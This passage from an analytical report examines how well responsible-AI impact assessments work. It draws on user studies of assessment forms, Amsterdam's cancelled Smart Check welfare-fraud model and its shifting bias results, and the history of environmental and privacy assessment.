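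The students answered the same questions before and after using the forms. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, on a scale where 5 meant "very concerned", and half changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their concerns also shifted toward the issues emphasized in the form they had used. Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the US form, the only one with a question about effects on children, began to worry about children.

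The forms therefore seem to influence what people think about, which makes it more serious when a form omits a harm. But Johnson and Heidari had no comparison group that discussed the chatbot for the same time without a form, and they did not test for statistical significance. The students also had no real product to change. One of them, out of curiosity, wanted the Canadian form to show which other answers would give a lower score. A department could use that feature to avoid its duties.

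Real teams can show little interest in assessments. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing and interviewing staff at a technology organisation. Its governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists largely ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. The study covered a single organisation, and Nahar and colleagues relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record.

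They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no strong interest in the subject. Each assessed their own project using two parts of Microsoft's template. Everyone did the first part unaided. For the second, Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned people to read either ordinary AI-written stories about harms their project might cause or "sticky" ones, which an AI system had revised to be more concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a maintenance model delays repairs to a little-used lift until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

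| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first part, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second part, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants and asked whether they had done anything as a result. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little beyond vague plans.

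These replies are some of the most direct evidence that an assessment exercise can change real products, but they are weak evidence because there are very few of them, nobody checked them, and people who had changed something were probably more likely to answer. The experiment also compared two ways of helping people with a form, so it can't show the effect of the form itself.

Other experiments stop before there is a product to change. In *Privy* (2025), 24 participants each spent 40 minutes finding privacy risks in a product concept and proposing safeguards, and privacy experts evaluated the reports. Such a study can show which tool leads to a better report, but not whether a manager would act on it. The audio-streaming company's assessments did lead to product changes, but it isn't known how many.

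### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The most detailed evidence on a single system comes from Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly due to an algorithm. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

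Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The main story, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), draws on interviews with officials and critics. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the data analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

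Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants for social assistance and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. More than half of its investigations found no wrongdoing. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

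The safeguards went well beyond a form:

- The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect.
- The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.
- The city completed a data protection impact assessment and a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms, among others listed in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry.
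- An investigator had to confirm each flag before a full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.
- The city consulted its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which all approved.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council then stopped taking part, and the city continued the experiment.

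### The bias tests

Amsterdam's test of fairness was whether the model wrongly flagged the same share of each group. The city chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures give a different picture of the same original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
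| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the top two measures and against Dutch applicants on the bottom one. If the groups differ in how many applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure will widen it on another, so someone has to decide which error matters most.

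To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation counted for more, as did non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and the reverse cases counted for less. This nearly closed the gap by nationality, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The bias then changed direction in live use:

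| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western applicants | Men |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

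The pilot ran for several months in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications and, unlike earlier checks, had consequences for applicants. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, although it had appeared 20% more accurate in internal tests.

Part of the failure probably came from a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

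Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The public register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and chooses cases better than staff do. It does not include the city's reasons for giving up on the model.

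### Did the process work?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how people involved drew opposite lessons. On one reading, the process worked because the city tested a risky system on a limited scale, measured the results honestly and stopped. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

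The testing also revealed bias among Amsterdam's caseworkers, and the city then went back to relying on them. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision." The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

On the other reading, Smart Check shows that some systems can't be fixed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He warned before the pilot that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off. His deeper objection was to judging people by predictions based on past behaviour, which a fairer model would still do. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such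 as when profiling is justified. The city told councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

Both readings are partly right. The pilot gave the city strong evidence, and officials acted on it. But the written assessments hadn't kept the model from being used on real applicants, and the expert bodies had approved it. The one group that asked the city to stop could not force it to. If its objection had been binding, the project would have ended 20 months earlier, before the model scored a live application.

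The political damage Groot Wassink expected also mattered. He said other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot that showed "enormous bias". In a city with no recent scandal and no council to answer to, the same results might have led to another year of testing.

### What older assessments achieved

Environmental assessment has a much longer record. The US law that introduced it in 1970 doesn't make agencies choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

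In a 2004 research review, *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore and colleagues concluded that environmental assessment played a limited role in design and approval decisions despite decades of practice. They mainly blamed its weak connection to how officials make those decisions. They also suggested that assessments might slowly change how organisations and professions think, but the size of any effect was largely unknown.

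Some agencies did better than others. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. He traced the influence of assessments to environmental specialists inside an agency and critics outside it who could sue. The specialists could win arguments with engineers by pointing to the risk of a lawsuit, and the critics needed the information the specialists had put on record.

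The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen described a less visible effect in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). An agency can avoid a full environmental study by adding enough safeguards to conclude that a project will have no significant impact. This gives it a reason to improve the project early, but agencies seldom checked afterwards whether the safeguards had worked. Canada's deduction for mitigation gives departments a similar incentive, so it also needs follow-up checks.

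Outside pressure can also weaken, as it did in May 2025 when the Supreme Court told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies on the content of environmental studies. If Taylor was right, specialists inside the agencies will find it harder to win arguments.

Privacy assessments show a similar pattern. US agencies have had to carry them out since 2002 for many new systems that handle personal information. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) compares how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled plans to use radio chips in travel documents. Both had the same legal duty, but Homeland Security, which had an expert privacy officer with some independence and privacy staff working within its programmes, took privacy more seriously. The State Department strengthened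 the protection of its passport chips after heavy public criticism. Two cases can't prove what caused the difference, but they fit Taylor's account.

### Are the tools too young, or is self-assessment the problem?

There are two common explanations for the weak results of AI assessments. One is that the tools are new and will improve with standards and practice. The other is that an organisation with an interest in launching a product can't be trusted to assess it. They predict different things:

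| | The tools are young | Self-assessment can't do the job |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen over time | Better forms and training lead to more changes in products | The paperwork improves, but costly findings still go nowhere |
| Where products should change most | In organisations with the best tools and the most experience | Where outsiders can block, punish or embarrass the organisation |
| What would count against it | Good tools and long practice with little effect | Organisations that give up valuable products without outside pressure |

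There is evidence that practice is improving. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023, fairness testing and documentation often depended on a few enthusiasts. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, earlier testing and, in some companies, performance targets for good documentation.

Inexperience also explains some failures that have little to do with self-interest. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that people lack the expertise or training for the work. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. An independent auditor could make the same mistake. The experiment with sticky stories supports this explanation, because better material made people work harder on the form even though no regulator was watching.

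Other findings don't fit it. More than 120 of the studies, from 2019 to 2025, report that companies give this work a low priority compared with other AI development. The studies don't measure how many companies do so, since most rely on interviews and participants came mainly from the US and Europe. But the complaint has persisted while the tools have improved. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, good templates and patient coaching made little difference, and one developer said she would use the templates only if they were compulsory. Environmental assessment still seems to depend on outside pressure after more than 50 years.

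The second explanation fits the enforcement cases, in which TikTok and Snap acted after a regulator threatened to suspend their products. But its strongest form is wrong, because Amsterdam stopped its own model after assessing it, and the audio-streaming company improved some of its products without being ordered to.

Inexperience therefore seems to better explain why teams overlook some harms, and self-interest why they find others and don't act on them. Standards and training should help teams notice more harms. Getting teams to act on the harms they find requires someone who doesn't gain from the launch and has the power to delay it.

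Even Amsterdam is an easy case for self-assessment, because Smart Check performed badly and the city lost little by giving it up. A harder test is a profitable product that works as intended and harms people. If a company dropped one because of its own assessment, with no regulator, court or journalist involved, that would be strong evidence that self-assessment can work. The AI applications that Microsoft declined to build might include a case like this, but the company hasn't published enough about them to tell.
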